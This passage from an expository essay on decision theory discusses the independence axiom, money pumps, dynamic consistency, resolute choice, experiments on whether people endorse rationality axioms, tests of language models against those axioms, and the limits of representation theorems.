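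Minimax regret violates the part of Milnor's ordering axiom that economists call the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, uses violations of this principle to identify which situations an agent treats as ambiguous. A maximin agent satisfies this principle but violates the independence axiom of expected utility. Neither choice is obviously wrong, but someone may be able to change a regret minimiser's decision by adding another bet to its options.

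### When nearly obeying independence is enough

Even if independence is too strict, an agent who nearly satisfies it might still be nearly an expected-utility maximiser. Chambers and Echenique (2026), in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, work out when this is true.

One result for lotteries relaxes the indifference version of independence. If an agent is indifferent between two lotteries and we mix each with the same third lottery, some change of less than ε in one of the mixing probabilities must make the agent indifferent between the mixtures. If the agent's preferences are also complete, transitive and continuous, a utility function represents them and is close to an expected-utility function. When both functions are scaled from 0 to 1 and there are n possible prizes, they differ by less than n²ε. With three prizes and an ε of 0.001, the difference is less than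 0.009.

The adjustment needed to remove a violation of independence can be small. People usually prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but they prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. This violates independence because the second choice is the first with both probabilities divided by four. One standard model of people's choices reproduces this pattern, and according to Chambers and Echenique, raising the 25% chance of $3,000 to 27% removes the violation.

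Continuity is essential here because the worst-outcome agent satisfies the relaxed axiom but does not maximise expected utility. If it ranks two lotteries equally, it still does so after each is mixed with the same third lottery. But its score drops abruptly when a bad outcome becomes possible, which violates continuity.

For acts, Chambers and Echenique measure a violation by how far the value of an even mixture of two acts can be from the average of their values. Let φ(x, y) be a limit on this gap for acts x and y whose payoffs are amounts of money. If

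φ(x, y) + ½φ(2x, 2y) + ¼φ(4x, 4y) + …

never exceeds some number Θ for any two acts, then the agent's valuations are within Θ of an expected-utility maximiser's. When no violation exceeds $1, for example, the total is at most $2.

Large stakes matter because violations that double along with the stakes make the sum infinite, while violations that stay the same size contribute less and less to it. The agent with the uncertain coin values $10 on heads and $10 on tails at $4 each, and their even mixture at $5, a gap of $1. Doubling the bets doubles the gap to $2, and half of that is again $1, so every term in the sum is at least $1. The sum is also infinite for any worst-prior agent whose set contains more than one measure, because doubling every payoff doubles the agent's scores.

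This rules out a single limit on the difference for all stakes, but the agent's valuations may still be close to expected utility for small bets. When payoffs lie between $0 and $10, its valuations differ by at most $1 from those of someone who gives heads a probability of one half. For payoffs up to $10 million, the difference can reach $1 million.

Other models of caution, such as the "smooth ambiguity" model of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, don't have this problem. In that model, the agent assigns a probability to each candidate measure. It finds the expected payoff z under each measure, applies a function f to it, and averages the results. If f(z) = z − e^(−z), the second term almost disappears when z is large, and the agent's valuations are never more than 1 from the expected payoff under the average measure. Chambers and Echenique argue that behaviour at high stakes determines whether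 an expected-utility approximation exists. They don't claim that people stop minding ambiguity when the stakes are high.

### Is nature an opponent?

Bayesians, who think a rational agent should have a single probability measure, object that the worst-prior agent treats nature as an adversary. Hart and colleagues also describe the agent as behaving as if an opponent could choose any measure in C. Such an opponent exists in a zero-sum game, but the balls in the urn don't change when someone places a bet.

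The agent assumes a different urn for each bet. It scores Black as if there were no black balls, and Red-or-yellow as if there were 60 black balls. Suppose each bet costs $40. If the agent considers every composition possible, it refuses both bets, because their scores are 0 and 33.3. But exactly one of them must win, so buying both would cost $80 and pay $100 for certain. An expected-utility maximiser with the same utilities would buy at least one, because the two probabilities of winning add up to 1. The worst-prior agent would buy the pair if someone offered it as a package, so it can still make the profit. How much it values either bet therefore depends on what else it holds.

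Another part of the objection is that the rule isn't especially cautious about losses. Suppose one of two states obtains and we have no information about their chances. Plan A gives a 1% chance of winning $1,100 and a 99% chance of losing $10 in both states, so its expected value is $1.10. Plan B pays $1 in one state and $20 in the other. If utility equals dollars, the agent chooses A, which will almost certainly lose money, over B, which can't. It assumes the worst about the state, but it still uses expected utility to weigh the known odds. To avoid losses, it would need a utility function that gives them more weight, and an expected-utility maximiser can have one too.

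Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, explain Ellsberg's choices as a habit carried over from situations where someone else can manipulate the odds. If a stranger offers you a bet on an urn he filled himself, he may know which colour is rare, so suspicion makes sense. Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider the same suspicion a mistake in an experiment where nobody can change the odds. Dominiak and Duersch (2015), in *Benevolent and Malevolent Ellsberg Games*, likewise question whether people see the task as a decision made alone, since they might see it as a game in which another player decides what goes into the urn.

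A defender of the worst-prior rule can reply that the opponent is only a way of describing the formula. No opponent appears in Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms, and an agent can obey them without believing in one, just as an agent can maximise expected utility without calculating it. The agent does need a reason to value hedges, and not knowing the odds seems to be one. The Bayesian must also say where a single probability comes from. It is natural to treat the colours alike when 60 balls are black or yellow, but most uncertain events, such as a war or a stock market crash, have no such symmetry. We know enough about them to think some possibilities likelier than others, but not enough to justify an exact probability.

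This is a good reason not to claim more precision than the evidence supports, but it doesn't justify using the minimum. An agent with the same set could score acts by their highest expected utility, or by a compromise between the highest and lowest. The uncertainty aversion axiom rules these out, but someone who would rather bet on the unknown colours will reject it. The reply also doesn't settle how large the set should be. The theorem derives C from the agent's preferences, not its evidence. Two people who know the same things about the urn can therefore have different sets, and we can't tell from their bets alone whether one believes something different or is just more cautious.

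## Arguments from sequences of choices

The arguments about independence so far concern single choices. Someone who values guarantees or hedges can resist them by saying that a lottery matters as a whole. That reply is harder to defend when the agent chooses after part of the lottery has played out.

### Hammond's argument

*Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (Hammond, 1988) studied how agents behave in decision trees. A tree has points where the agent chooses, points where chance events occur with known probabilities, and points where an uncertain state of the world is revealed. A *plan* specifies what the agent will do at every choice it might reach.

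We can see the core of the argument in a single tree. With probability p the agent gets to choose between lotteries A and B, and otherwise it gets C. Planning to choose A then amounts to the mixture pA + (1 − p)C, and planning to choose B amounts to pB + (1 − p)C. The argument needs four premises:

- *Possibility*: the agent could face this tree, whatever A, B, C and p are.
- *Reduction*: at the start, the agent ranks plans only by the probabilities they give to outcomes.
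- *Dynamic consistency*: a plan is acceptable to the agent at the start exactly when carrying it out is acceptable when the time comes.
- *Decision-Tree Separability*, as in the earlier money pumps: only what the agent can still reach affects its choice.

Suppose the agent has reached the choice between A and B. Separability implies that choosing A is acceptable exactly when A ≽ B, as if C had never been possible. Dynamic consistency implies that choosing A is acceptable exactly when planning to choose it was acceptable. Reduction implies that this plan was acceptable exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C. So A ≽ B holds exactly when the mixtures rank the same way, which is the two-way version of independence.

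Hammond divides the premises differently. He requires an agent to behave at any point in a tree as it would if the tree started there, and he requires what it ends up with to depend only on which consequences are available, not on the tree's structure. He calls the second condition *consequentialism*, though other writers often use the word for separability. His conditions imply completeness, transitivity and independence, so only continuity needs a separate assumption. The argument therefore doesn't count against an agent who minimises the chance of death before considering money, since that agent violates only continuity. In *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, a forum post about the paper, Grilo (2026) reports that Hammond regards an article he published in 2022 as an advance on it.

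### Three ways through a tree

To see what happens when an agent violates independence, take someone who follows Gilboa's rule, with a weight of 0.6 on a lottery's expected utility and 0.4 on its minimum. Let utility be millions of dollars. The agent holds a ticket that depends on the roll of a die. On a 1 or 2 the ticket pays nothing, and on any other number it gives the agent a coin toss for $3 million. A trader makes up to two offers:

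1. Before the roll, the agent can pay $100,000 to keep the ticket and have the trader leave.
2. If the agent refuses and the die lands on 3 or higher, the trader offers to swap the coin toss for a certain $1 million.

| Plan | What it gives | Score at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | 1/3 chance of $3 million | 0.6 |
| Pay the trader to leave | 1/3 chance of $3 million, minus $100,000 in every case | 0.5 |
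| Refuse, then swap | 2/3 chance of $1 million | 0.4 |

At the start, the agent most wants to refuse both offers. But if the second offer arrives, the certain million scores 1 and the coin toss scores 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9, so the agent then prefers to swap.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three approaches to problems like this. A *naive* chooser starts on the plan it ranks best without considering whether it will follow through. Here it refuses the first offer and, after a good roll, accepts the second, so it carries out the plan it ranked last.

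A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what it will do later. It sees that refusing the first offer would lead to the swap, which makes refusing worth only 0.4, so it pays the trader. The encyclopedia's example is Ulysses, who has his crew tie him to the mast because he expects the sirens' song to make him stay on their island. The song changes what Ulysses wants, whereas our agent keeps the same ranking of lotteries and only the lotteries it can still get change.

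A *resolute* chooser adopts the best plan and keeps to it. It refuses both offers and pays nothing, but after a good roll it has to turn down a guaranteed million that it prefers to the coin toss.

### The pump for independence

The sophisticated chooser is money-pumped, because it knowingly pays for a ticket it could have kept for free. It ends up $100,000 poorer than if it had refused both offers, however the die and the coin land. It would have paid any fee below $200,000.

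In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson uses a tree of this form against anyone who strictly prefers A to B but strictly prefers pB + (1 − p)C to pA + (1 − p)C. He relies on the premises of his money pump against cyclic preferences, including backward induction and Decision-Tree Separability. Unlike his argument for the full strict version of independence, this one doesn't assume completeness or transitivity, so an agent can't avoid it by arguing that its preferences may be incomplete.

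Gustafsson has another money pump for the Allais choices. Suppose a fair coin decides whether you hold Eleven (an 11% chance of $1 million) or Almost (an 89% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million). If you make the usual choices, you would pay a little to swap Eleven for Ten, or Almost for Sure. But before the toss, you have a 50% chance of $1 million, a 5% chance of $5 million and a 45% chance of nothing, whether or not you will swap. You can therefore foresee that you will pay for a swap that doesn't change your overall chances. If someone offers before the toss not to propose the swap, in return for a slightly smaller fee, you will accept.

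The same scheme works against Ellsberg's choices. Suppose the coin decides whether someone with those preferences gets Red-or-yellow or Black. They would pay to swap Red-or-yellow for Black-or-yellow, and Black for Red. Before the toss, the original pair of bets and the swapped pair both win with probability one half, whatever colour the ball is.

### The worst-outcome agent never reverses

The worst-outcome agent violates independence through ties, so these pumps don't work on it. A tree's worst outcome is the worst one found in any of its branches, so improving the worst outcome in one branch can't make the tree's worst outcome worse. Choosing the best option at each point therefore always carries out a plan that was among the best at the start.

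In the trader's tree, the ticket might pay nothing. Paying $100,000 would lower the worst outcome from $0 to a loss of $100,000, so the agent refuses. The same reasoning applies to a worst-state agent, because the tree's worst state is the worst of its branches' worst states.

A maximin agent may still choose a bad plan when two plans tie. Suppose it rolls a die, gets nothing on a 1 or 2, and otherwise chooses between $1 million and $2 million. If it chooses after a good roll, it takes the $2 million. Before the roll, both plans have a worst outcome of nothing, so the agent is indifferent between them and may choose the $1 million if it has to commit then. It might also sign a contract before the roll to hand over half its winnings, but it has no reason to sign, so an exploiter couldn't count on it.

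Gustafsson turns such ties into a strict reversal by adding a dominance principle, under which making any possible prize in a lottery slightly worse makes the lottery strictly worse. Suppose the agent is indifferent between a chance of $2 million and the same chance of $1 million. By the principle, the same chance of $1,999,999 is worse than the chance of $2 million, and therefore worse than the chance of $1 million. But the agent would rather have $1,999,999 outright than $1 million, so it could now be pumped.

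Gustafsson thinks that even a risk-averse person should accept the principle, because the worse prize adds no safety. I find that persuasive, but a maximin agent already violates the principle in a single choice, and the money pump works only against an agent that accepts the principle. The argument from sequences therefore adds nothing to the earlier objection that the agent ignores improvements in its better outcomes.

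### Hearing about the yellow ball

The worst-prior agent can reverse a strict preference. *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider 2002) shows this with the three-colour urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. (The paper uses blue and green instead of black and yellow.) Suppose the agent considers any number of black balls from 15 to 45 possible. Someone draws a ball, tells the agent whether it is yellow, and reveals the exact colour later.

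The agent updates each prior separately by Bayes' rule. If there are 15 black balls and the ball isn't yellow, the chance of red is 30/45, or 2/3. If there are 45 black balls, it is 30/75, or 0.4. With utility equal to dollars and a prize of $100, the bets score as follows.

| What the agent knows | Red-or-yellow | Black-or-yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50 | 66.7 |
| The ball isn't yellow | 40 | 33.3 |
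| The ball is yellow | 100 | 100 |

Before hearing whether the ball is yellow, the agent strictly prefers Black-or-yellow to Red-or-yellow. If it hears that the ball is yellow, it is indifferent between them, and if it hears that the ball isn't yellow, it strictly prefers Red-or-yellow. The agent therefore knows in advance that it will no longer prefer Black-or-yellow, whatever it hears.

The preference changes because winning on yellow protected the agent against an urn with few black balls. Once the agent knows that the ball isn't yellow, the bet wins only if the ball is black.

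*Updating preferences with multiple priors* (2007) presents a similar problem as two decision trees. In both, the agent chooses between betting on red and betting on black if the ball isn't yellow. A yellow ball pays nothing in one tree and the full prize in the other. At the start, the agent plans to bet on red in the tree where yellow pays nothing and on black in the other. But once it learns that the ball isn't yellow, the two trees offer the same choice. An agent that ignores the yellow branch must then choose the same colour in both, so it abandons one of its plans, whether it updates by Bayes' rule or by any other rule.

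The agent can keep both plans if the way it updates depends on what the yellow branch pays. Suppose that in the tree where yellow pays, the agent responds to the news by keeping only the priors with at least 30 black balls. Black now scores 50 and red 40, so the agent still bets on black. In the other tree it keeps all the priors and still bets on red. But its view of the urn after the same news then depends on what it would have won if the ball had been yellow.

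### Paying not to know

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an expected-utility maximiser never does worse in expectation by looking at free evidence before choosing. Suppose the agent will learn which of several events E has occurred, and write U(f | E) for the expected utility of act f given E. If the agent updates by Bayes' rule, then

Σ P(E) · max over f of U(f | E) ≥ max over f of Σ P(E) · U(f | E).

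The left-hand side is the value of choosing after the news, and the right-hand side is the value of choosing without it. The inequality holds because the agent can always ignore the news and choose the same act in every case.

A sophisticated worst-prior agent can't count on ignoring the news. If it waits to hear whether the ball is yellow, it will bet on red when the ball isn't. Waiting is therefore worth the same to it as Red-or-yellow, which scores 50, while betting on Black-or-yellow immediately scores 66.7. The agent would pay up to $16.67 to place its bet before hearing free information.

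The agent pays to avoid the information because it expects to act on it in a way that it now disapproves of. If it could bind itself to bet on black, hearing the news would do it no harm. The agent that paid the trader $100,000 did so for the same reason, though it was avoiding a later choice rather than information. The worst-outcome agent never pays to avoid free information, since choosing separately in each branch can't lower its score.

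According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Buchak defends some refusals of free evidence by distinguishing two kinds of rationality. Looking at more evidence may be rational for the sake of an agent's beliefs but a poor means to its other ends. This explains how a refusal could be sensible given the agent's preferences, but it doesn't show that the preferences themselves are sensible. Someone who finds it absurd to pay to stay ignorant about an urn will count that willingness to pay against the preferences.

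### A set of priors that fits the order of the news

Epstein and Schneider found which sets of priors avoid the conflict and called them *rectangular*. In our example, a rectangular set must contain every prior we can make by combining one member's chance of yellow with another's chances of red and black given that the ball isn't yellow.

The agent's original set isn't rectangular. One of its members has 15 black balls and 45 yellow ones, so the chance that the ball isn't yellow is 0.5. Another has 45 black balls, so the chance of red is 0.4 if the ball isn't yellow. Multiplying these two chances gives a chance of red of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. No urn in the set gives this probability, because the agent knows that exactly a third of the balls are red.

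Adding all such combinations lets the chance of red range from 0.2 to about 0.56. At the start, Red-or-yellow still scores 50, but Black-or-yellow now scores only 44.4. The agent prefers Red-or-yellow from the beginning and still prefers it if the ball isn't yellow, so it never abandons its plan. But the set of priors was meant to explain the opposite preference. The agent also treats the chance of red as uncertain even though it has counted the red balls.

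Epstein and Schneider assume that every prior gives every event a positive probability, and that preferences at every stage satisfy adapted versions of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms. They prove that such preferences are dynamically consistent exactly when the set of priors is rectangular and the agent updates each prior by Bayes' rule. They acknowledge that dynamic consistency is problematic for the urn, but find it natural where uncertainty unfolds one step at a time. Suppose a price moves up or down by one each day, and the agent thinks that the chance of a rise is between 0.4 and 0.6 every day, whatever happened before. A prior that takes one day's chance from one prior and the next day's from another is then not strange. Epstein and Schneider add that the set in the formula needn't be a list of the hypotheses the agent believes possible, since it also reflects reasoning backwards from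 later choices.

Rectangularity depends on the order in which news arrives. If the agent were going to hear first whether the ball is red, its original set would already be rectangular, because every prior in it gives red the same chance. It would then need one set of priors for news about yellow and another for news about red.

Such an agent can therefore be dynamically consistent, ignore closed branches and still violate independence. This does not contradict Hammond's theorem, which requires consistency in every tree, whereas Epstein and Schneider fix one order of information in advance. The set of all probability measures is rectangular for every order, which fits with the fact that the worst-state agent never makes strict reversals. However, Epstein and Schneider's theorem excludes that set because some of its measures assign events zero probability.

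Knox (2003), in *Foundations for Learning How to Invest when Returns are Uncertain*, keeps consistency but lets the agent consider branches that can no longer occur. His condition allows more sets of priors than rectangularity does. Knox argues that ignoring such branches is attractive under full independence but can be very unattractive without it. Hill (2020) argues that the standard treatments state dynamic consistency wrongly, and that a better formulation removes its conflict with preferences that violate expected utility.

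### In defence of keeping to the plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen and the economist Mark Machina rejected separability to defend agents who violate independence. McClennen developed the theory of resolute choice in a 1990 book. A resolute agent evaluates whole plans at the start, and branches it can no longer reach can still affect its later choices.

The earlier gift example shows why this can be reasonable. Garrabrant's rule ranked a coin toss above giving the gift directly to either person. A parent who follows that rule and looks only at what can still happen would toss again after every result and never give the gift. Keeping to the first toss seems better. If it favours Bob, he can fairly have the gift because Alice had her chance. A defender of independence will reply that a fair procedure is part of the outcome, but our agent with the ticket can't say the same about a die roll.

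Gustafsson lists six ways an agent might keep to a plan and rejects them all. In the trader's tree, the agent has to keep the coin toss after a good roll, although it would prefer the certain million if it hadn't made a plan.

| Approach | How the agent keeps to the plan | Gustafsson's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-preferential | It keeps the toss while preferring the million | Choosing against one's overall preference is irrational |
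| Revision | Adopting the plan makes it prefer the toss | Having to change the original preferences suggests that they were irrational |
| Constraint | Adopting the plan makes it unable to swap | The agent can still swap, and binding itself would be an extra option that the tree doesn't contain |
| Second-order | A higher-order preference for steadfastness makes it keep the toss | Such a preference belongs among the overall preferences that the axioms already cover |
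| Fine-grained | It counts "keeping to the plan" as part of the outcome | The reasons for the plan no longer apply, so caring about it for its own sake is irrational |
| Conservative | It keeps to the plan unless it prefers not to | This doesn't help an agent who prefers the million, and it isn't irrational to depart from a plan one doesn't prefer |

Gustafsson's objection to the constraint and revision approaches also applies when the agent can bind itself. We should then add binding to the decision tree as an option, and a trader can attach a cost to it. If the cost is high enough, the agent faces the original problem again.

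A defender of resolute choice can answer the charge of acting against one's preferences by saying that the agent's real preference is for a plan and doesn't change after the die lands. On this view, the preference for a certain million over a coin toss applies only when that choice is the whole problem, and here it is only part of one. This answer is coherent, but it assumes that separability is false, so it won't persuade anyone who thinks that what might have happened no longer matters. Gustafsson's objections have the opposite weakness, because they assume that the reasons for choosing a plan no longer apply once a branch of the decision tree can't be reached.

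Under resolute choice, what an agent chooses also depends on when it planned. Two agents with the same preferences may face the same choice between a million and a coin toss. The one that made a resolute plan before the die was rolled keeps the toss, while the one that has just arrived takes the million. It is hard to see why this difference in their histories should matter so much when neither agent cares about the past for its own sake.

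### Independence and the parallel postulate

Kendiukhov (2026) brought the debate to a wider audience with *On The Independence Axiom*, an essay on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. The essay compares independence to Euclid's parallel postulate. Mathematicians tried for centuries to derive that postulate from Euclid's other axioms, until János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky found that denying it leads to a different but consistent geometry. Kendiukhov thinks decision theorists should likewise stop trying to justify independence and instead explore what happens without it.

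His main argument is that Hammond derives independence from dynamic consistency and separability together, so an agent can give up separability, keep to its plans and avoid exploitation. As we have seen, this is true of resolute agents. The analogy with geometry is also sound in that independence doesn't follow from the other axioms, as Buchak's theory shows. But Hammond and Gustafsson derive independence by adding premises about sequences of choices, and the dispute is about whether rationality requires those premises.

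The essay originally described sophisticated choosers as immune to money pumps too. Elliott Thornley, whose defence of incomplete preferences was discussed earlier, pointed out in a comment that this is wrong on the usual definition of a money pump. Kendiukhov accepted the correction and added a note.

Thornley also objected to the essay's list of theories that relax independence. Kendiukhov treats their number as evidence that the axiom is too strong, but Quiggin's theory and the cumulative prospect theory of Tversky and Kahneman describe how people choose, not how they should. Buchak's theory is a better example. Kendiukhov replied that he was impressed that separate lines of research had all relaxed the same axiom. This convergence may only show that people often violate the axiom.

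The essay's alternative is *ergodicity economics*, a research programme associated with Ole Peters, in which agents maximise the long-run growth rate of their wealth. Suppose a bet is equally likely to multiply your wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6. Each round raises expected wealth by 5%, but a win followed by a loss multiplies wealth by 0.9, so someone who keeps betting everything will almost certainly end up with very little. An agent who maximises growth therefore turns the bet down.

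Kendiukhov presents this agent as naturally resolute, and cited it in reply when Thornley raised Gustafsson's objections. Since the agent always wants the highest growth over the whole sequence, it never has to act against its preferences or revise them. But for bets that multiply wealth, maximising growth means maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. That is an expected utility, so the agent obeys independence and is never tempted to abandon its plan. Kendiukhov argues that the right utility function changes with the process, for example from logarithmic to linear when gains add up instead of compounding. One commenter replied that sticking to a plan proves nothing, because agents who obey independence also do that. Kendiukhov would need a case where the agent keeps to its plan even though it would choose differently if it considered the remaining choices afresh.

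The same commenter found a mistake in the essay's defence of the Allais choices. Kendiukhov argues that a large safety net lets people take more risk with the rest of a gamble. In the Allais choices, people play safe when the shared tickets pay $1 million and take the risk when those tickets pay nothing, which is the opposite of what his argument implies.

The essay also claims support from *updateless decision theory*, under which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before observing anything, with a response for every possible observation. Wei Dai, who proposed the theory in 2009, commented that it came partly from asking what happens without independence. But his original account used expected utility for uncertainty about mathematics, as a placeholder until someone found the right approach, and he said the problem was still open. An updateless agent can rank whole policies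 by expected utility, and so obey independence when comparing policies, even though its response to a particular observation depends on what it might have observed instead.

Kendiukhov's sequel, *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* (2026), makes the more cautious claim that rejecting independence doesn't by itself make an agent inconsistent, and that its coherence depends on how it ranks gambles, what it supposes when it considers an act, and how its earlier plans bind its later choices. An agent can avoid overturning its own plans by committing in advance or by restricting its beliefs, but each remedy prevents only particular failures.

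## What people accept on reflection, and what a representation theorem proves

The arguments from sequences of choices rest on premises such as separability, which defenders of resolute choice reject. An older defence of the axioms is that they are self-evident. If so, people who understand an axiom should accept it and want to correct their own violations, as Savage did after making the Allais choices. Researchers have tested this prediction.

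### Showing people an argument

In an early study from 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon gave people choices in which they were likely to violate several axioms, discussed the violations with them and let them change their minds. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) says that experiments of that period had small samples and weak or no incentives, and that the experimenter often guided the discussion. Someone who changes their answer after talking to an expert may have recognized a mistake or may just want to be polite.

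In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky used written arguments instead. They gave 29 people a version of the Allais choices. People who violated the sure-thing principle then read an argument for obeying it, and people who obeyed it read Allais's reasons for violating it. Everyone chose again, and violating the principle was still the most common response. But no money was at stake, and 29 people are too few to support firm conclusions.

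Economists later repeated the experiment with 147 people and real money. About 41% violated the principle before reading an argument, and the share was about the same afterwards, but many individuals switched. The 60 people who had violated the principle read the argument for it, and 32 of them changed their choices to obey it. Half of those 32 had started with the opposite of Allais's pattern, taking the risk where he would play safe and vice versa, which has no obvious defence. The 87 who had obeyed the principle read Allais's reasons, and 31 of them switched to the choices he defended. If the principle were self-evident, his reasons shouldn't have persuaded more than a third of them.

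### Asking people about the axiom itself

An argument from an experimenter carries some authority. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, therefore had people say which axioms they wanted to follow before showing them their own violations. Their 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, went through three stages:

1. They saw each axiom as a rule about coloured circles, which stood for unknown lotteries. They decided whether the rule should make a choice for them or whether they would rather choose for themselves.
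2. They chose between lotteries of the kind that had produced violations in earlier experiments.
3. If their choices broke a rule they had picked, they saw the rule and the choices side by side. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

Any of these decisions could determine a participant's payment. Nielsen and Rehbeck included the reverse of each axiom to check whether people would pick whatever rule an experimenter offered. Under the reverse of independence, for example, someone who chooses A over B should choose the mixture with B over the mixture with A.

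The last three columns of the table give the percentage of violations that ended in each way. A few ended differently.

| Rule | People who picked it | Changed the lottery choices | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms | About 85% | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 83% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Stochastic dominance | 90% | 29% | 21% | 49% |
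| Reverse of independence | 14% | 24% | 28% | 38% |

Picking an axiom didn't make people more likely to obey it, and three quarters of those who picked independence later violated it. Nielsen and Rehbeck count a violation as a mistake if the person changes their lottery choices to fit the axiom, since by then the person knows more than when they first chose. By this measure, nearly half of all violations were mistakes, and people seldom gave up the axiom.

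The result for independence is weaker. People changed their choices about twice as often as they dropped the axiom, but most often they did neither. In an online version with 500 people, 75% picked independence and 25% picked its reverse. Both groups changed choices that broke their chosen rule in 31% of cases, so these revisions may show only that some people like to stick to whatever they have said.

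Allais wanted to discover what is rational by observing people we have other reasons to consider rational. The cognitive reflection test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers, is a rough way to find such people. In the online experiment, people with below-average scores were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit the independence axiom as to give up the axiom (36% against 17%). Those with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either (27% against 30%). Nielsen and Rehbeck warn that this is only a correlation, but the result doesn't suggest that careful thinkers come to accept the axiom.

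### Which violations people treat as mistakes

Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the laboratory data one axiom at a time, allowing for many of the answers coming from the same person. People changed their choices more readily to fit the axiom than to fit its reverse for only two of the six axioms, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Minimax regret can violate the second of these when we add another option. Bayle and colleagues tested this second axiom on 451 new people and confirmed the result, with a smaller effect. They found no evidence that people regard violations of independence or stochastic dominance as mistakes.

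A maximin agent obeys both of the axioms that people treated as binding, and violates independence and strict stochastic dominance. This gives maximin only limited support. Few decision theorists defend violations of dominance, yet people in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment dropped that axiom more readily than independence. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to recognise a violation when an axiom involves mixtures, so someone who leaves a violation uncorrected may be confused rather than approve of it.

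Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, tried to make visible the reasons someone might have for violating an axiom. They described each pair of lotteries so that people could see what both would pay on the same random draw. One pair had these payments in euros:

| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | 0 | 30 | 9 | 0 |
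| Second lottery | 9 | 9 | 0 | 30 |

The first lottery dominates the second. Each gives a 20% chance of €30, but the first gives a 62% chance of at least €9 and the second gives 58%. Still, someone who takes the first may win nothing on a draw where the second would have paid €30. A person who wants to avoid regretting that outcome has a reason to take the dominated lottery.

Herweg and colleagues also left out the reversed rules, because absurd alternatives might make the ordinary axioms look better. All 237 people in their main analysis could revise all their decisions, whether or not they had picked the axiom. Only 40% picked *branch independence*, a version of the sure-thing principle for lotteries. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, 82% picked an axiom of this kind.

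Herweg and colleagues called a violation intentional if the person kept it and ended up rejecting the axiom, and a mistake if the person corrected it and ended up endorsing the axiom. About 70% of the violations that fitted either definition were intentional, but for dominance the two kinds were about equally common.

### What agreement can show

Since the presentation can matter so much, we can't give a single figure for how many people accept an axiom. Even universal agreement wouldn't make an axiom a requirement of rationality, because many people can share a mistake, such as the belief that a fair coin is due to land heads after a run of tails. People may also accept a general rule before they notice what it implies. Someone who endorses independence and then stands by the Allais choices has two conflicting judgements, and the experiment can't show which one is wrong.

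Disagreement is more informative, because calling an axiom self-evident is partly a prediction about what people will think when they consider it. Shafer (1986) goes further in *Savage Revisited*, arguing that we can't judge Savage's postulates separately from the facts about how people choose, because Savage's case for them relies on assumptions that experiments have refuted. If people who understand an axiom keep rejecting it, the axiom may still be correct, but its defenders need an argument for it, such as a money pump.

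In 2010 Itzhak Gilboa proposed a more personal standard, under which a choice is irrational for someone who would want to change it after seeing which axiom it violates. By this standard, Savage's first answers to Allais were irrational, but the same answers from Allais were not. Sugden (2020) and his co-authors reject one philosophical objection to the way Savage corrected himself, but deny that behavioural scientists can use his method to identify errors in other people's choices. A maximin agent who understands the axioms and wouldn't change anything also counts as rational on Gilboa's standard, so we can't use it to judge whether maximin is a good rule.

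### Testing language models

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested several families of language models on completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, and found that models comply more often when they reason before answering. One of these, a small Qwen3 model, still strongly preferred a known 50% chance of winning to an unknown one, as many people do with Ellsberg's urns. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, reports a 2025 finding by Mazeika and colleagues that larger models mostly satisfy the expected-utility axioms but sometimes have unappealing goals. Andrews proposes using representation theorems to evaluate and train models, since researchers can check the axioms from a model's answers to invented choices without deciding which answers are right. A model that passes is consistent, but Andrews stresses that its probabilities and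 utilities "could be terrible".

### From a theorem to a norm

Many philosophers have hoped to get more from representation theorems than a test of consistency. They use them to argue that we ought to maximise expected utility:

1. A rational agent's preferences satisfy the axioms.
2. We can represent any agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms as maximising expected utility.
3. Therefore, a rational agent maximises expected utility.

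The theorem proves the second step, and the disputes about continuity and independence concern the first. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, object that the conclusion doesn't follow even if both steps are true. The two steps show only that we can represent a rational agent as an expected-utility maximiser, just as we can represent a cash machine as a tireless bank clerk even though it isn't one. The conclusion is that the agent really has certain degrees of belief and desires, and chooses what they recommend.

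Meacham and Weisberg imagine Jones, who has a glass of aged whisky in front of him. Drinking it has the highest expected utility given what he believes and wants, but he pours it down the sink. His preferences may still satisfy every axiom, because they could be those of a consistent person who disapproves of drink. Jones would then have done everything the premises require while acting against his own desires.

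We could close the gap by assuming that the probabilities and utilities in the representation are the agent's actual degrees of belief and desires. Meacham and Weisberg reject this assumption both as a psychological claim and as a definition of "belief" and "desire". The psychological claim has no evidence for it, because it concerns agents who satisfy all the axioms, and real people don't. The definition makes the norm of maximising expected utility empty, because anyone who has beliefs and desires in this sense already follows the norm, and it doesn't apply to anyone who lacks them.

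Many people, for example, will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. We could say they still maximise expected utility because a large percentage discount gives them special satisfaction, but if we count every habit and bias behind a choice as part of its utility, telling people to maximise utility no longer gives them any advice.

### Rival representations

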